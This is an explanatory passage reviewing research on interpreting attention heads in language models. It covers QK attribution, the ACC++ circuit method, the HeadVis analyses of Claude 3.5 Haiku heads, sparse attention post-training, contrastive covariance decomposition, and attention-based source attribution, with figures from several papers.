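QK attribution explains scores, but a head's output depends on attention weights, and each weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. In the invented example, suppose "1776" and "1865" each score 0.4 from the pairs that involve years. Ignoring other positions, "1945", which scores 4.6, gets 97% of the weight. If the model had mistakenly marked all three options as correct, each would score 4.6 and get a third of the weight, but the explanation of the score for "1945" would be the same.

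Kamath and colleagues note that their method can calculate the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but that researchers have to look through these scores by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) directly account for the competition between positions in the softmax. Their method, ACC++, splits the output of each earlier head or MLP into the separate directions that a later head's QK circuit reads. It estimates how much each piece affects the attention weight after softmax, then removes the most influential pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. A piece that raises every position's score equally counts as having no effect, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

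The resulting circuits were typically 2 to 10 times smaller than those from an earlier version of the method that ignored softmax. GPT-2 small also used different circuits for the same task, depending on the order of the names in prompts like the one about Alice and Bob.

Interpreting the pieces is harder. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each piece, and a judge model check the description against texts where the piece was strong and against random texts. By this test, 63% of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description only has to fit the relevant texts significantly more often than the random ones. The share was lowest in the largest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

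### Heads with several jobs

A head's behaviour on one task can be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool in *HeadVis* for studying heads across a wide range of texts. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model also studied in the QK attribution paper.

One head was already known to track line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also attends from later tokens to earlier ones within numbers and long words. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which makes it less likely that they are all the same behaviour.

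When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, this fairly simple head attended strongly only up to 1986, although its attention patterns and QK attributions had both suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. An explanation can therefore fit every example examined so far and still fail on a new one.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers had no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. It seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, such as the right label in a sentiment classification task. The researchers think the head probably does one general job in all these cases, but they don't have a description of it precise enough to test.

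Induction can also go beyond copying exact words. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound at the end of the line, and its OV circuit copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. The usual score for detecting induction heads counts only exact repetitions, so it misses heads like this one.

### The city that does not belong

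The hardest case in *HeadVis* is a head that attends between places and people in ways that made little sense at first. The researchers guessed that it attends between things that don't belong together. They tested this with 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. If the head had no preference, the foreign city would get the most attention about 20% of the time.

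In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices reverse this, giving −0.47 for the country's own cities and about 0 for foreign ones. A country's own cities therefore get lower attention scores than foreign ones, and softmax shifts the weight to the foreign city.

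In ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Using QK attribution, Luger and colleagues found that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambian features at "a", so the attention map's label for that position was misleading.

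They then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This supports the explanation, because the word "a" was the same throughout. But with the other African countries the median was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the original 0.87. The researchers say they understand this head only partly, and some of the texts that activate it have nothing to do with places.

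Anthropic's own researchers produced these results, mostly by studying individual prompts and heads. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't fully repeat the experiments. It has published part of the HeadVis code, with a demonstration on Google's open model Gemma 3 1B. Nobody has yet found a way to split whole attention layers into simple units, as sparse autoencoders do with the residual stream, and Luger's team describes several obstacles. One is that a single behaviour might be spread over many heads, each of which looks meaningless or misleading alone. The team suspects this happens but has no confirmed example in a real language model.

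### Training attention to be sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error close to a set target. They apply the gates after softmax, so closing one doesn't increase the other weights, and a head can output nothing.

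Only 0.22% of connections stayed open in GPT-2 small, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Prediction became slightly worse; the targets allowed perplexity to rise by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo.

The sparse models had smaller circuits. To explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying prompt, the researchers needed 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. On other tasks, the original models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse models' circuits.

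They also built attribution graphs for GPT-2. When the sparse model completed "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. That difference is unusually large, but averaged over ten graphs at a threshold of 90%, the sparse model still needed 3.4 times fewer heads.

Draye and colleagues say that their "large" example agrees with the results of Kamath's team, who studied a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", but the agreement is loose. Features for "opposite" acted on the query side in Claude, where suppressing them made the model suggest synonyms of "petit", but mainly on the keys in the sparse GPT-2.

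More importantly, explaining the sparse model may not explain the original. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about adversarial models applies here, since two models can make similar predictions in different ways. Training may have removed redundant connections and exposed a mechanism that was already there, or it may have taught the model a simpler one. This matters less to someone who can use the sparse model instead, because they then only need to explain that model.

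### Looking for a chosen feature

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and leave errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without them. Their method starts with a property that the researcher suspects a head is looking for, such as whether a word names a fruit. It multiplies queries by the keys of matching words and averages the results, does the same with words that don't match, and subtracts one average from the other:

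ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Suppose the query is (1, 0.5), fruits have the key (1, 3), and other words have the key (−1, 3). The first average has the rows (1, 3) and (0.5, 1.5), and the second has (−1, 3) and (−0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2, 0) and (1, 0). The 3 shared by all the keys cancels, and only the first column is nonzero, which shows that the head detects fruit by the first entry of the key. With real vectors, a standard matrix decomposition finds the relevant directions.

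Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a given category, and in Llama each category corresponded to a single direction. Swapping these components between the keys of, for example, a fruit and an animal moved much but not all of the head's attention from one to the other, so these heads must also use something else.

In another task, the model was given a prompt listing which of nine boxes held which object and had to name the box with the jam. Some heads attended to that box based partly on the word "jam" and partly on the jam's position in the list. Changing either the component for the word or the one for the position moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Changing random directions had almost no effect.

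Researchers can also use the method to calculate how much of a score the chosen properties leave unexplained, so they don't mistake a partial account for a complete one. But they can find only properties they thought to look for. In tests on artificial data, the method also gave inaccurate results for properties that a head represented in too few dimensions. The interventions measured where the heads attended, so they explain the attention but don't show how much it affected the model's answer.

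### Predicting what matters from attention weights

Interventions can also show which attention weights to trust. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied models that answer questions about a document. They altered facts in the documents, such as by placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York, to tell whether an answer came from the document or from the model's training. When models answered from the document, patching about ten heads cut the probability of that answer to below 5%.

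One of those heads attended narrowly to the words containing the answer. Basu and colleagues used it to identify the source of each answer by choosing the sentence where the head's attention was highest. In tests with Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, this method was generally more accurate than asking the model for its source, using gradients, or searching for the most similar sentence. It also needed no extra runs of the model.

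However, the head attended to the same place when the model ignored the document and answered from memory. In those cases, the map would highlight a source that the model had not used. Strong enough attention to that place could still affect the answer. When the researchers increased it in several layers, the models switched to the document's answer on 92% of the questions they had answered from memory. The head's attention is therefore good evidence of where the document gives an answer, but weaker evidence that the model relied on it.

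Other researchers combine all the heads and use ablations to learn how much each one should count. Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for text in 2025. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea to models that reason about pictures. They divided each picture into regions, blocked all attention to some of them, and measured how much less likely the words the model had generated became. They then trained a linear formula to predict these effects from the attention weights, using 2,000 examples with 32 random combinations of blocked regions for each. The formula has one coefficient per head, so a head whose attention does little to predict the model's behaviour can get a coefficient near zero.

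The table shows how well different methods predicted the effects of blocking regions in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The values are average rank correlations.

| Method | Rank correlation | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Average attention over all heads | 0.40–0.41 | 0.02 |
| Gradient of the output | 0.62–0.64 | 2.5–3.1 |
| AttnLRP, which traces relevance back through the layers | 0.69–0.71 | 2.3–2.8 |
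| Attention weighted by the learned formula | 0.70–0.72 | 0.02–0.03 |

Random scores would normally have a correlation of about zero, so their 0.30 suggests that part of this measure is easy to predict, perhaps because blocking more regions usually has a larger effect. Average attention is only slightly better than random scores, which fits the sceptics' case from 2019. But the learned formula uses the same weights and does as well as much slower methods, so the weights contain information about what matters, and averaging the heads hides most of it.

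The formula works better on the type of problem it was trained on. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 0.70 to 0.74 on that type and 0.53 to 0.65 on others, though training on a mixture mostly solved this. More seriously, its predictions became less accurate when the model went on to give a wrong answer, starting about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. Kang and colleagues, who trained the formula only on examples with correct answers, suggest using that decline as an early warning. But it also makes the formula least reliable when a user is trying to find out what went wrong.
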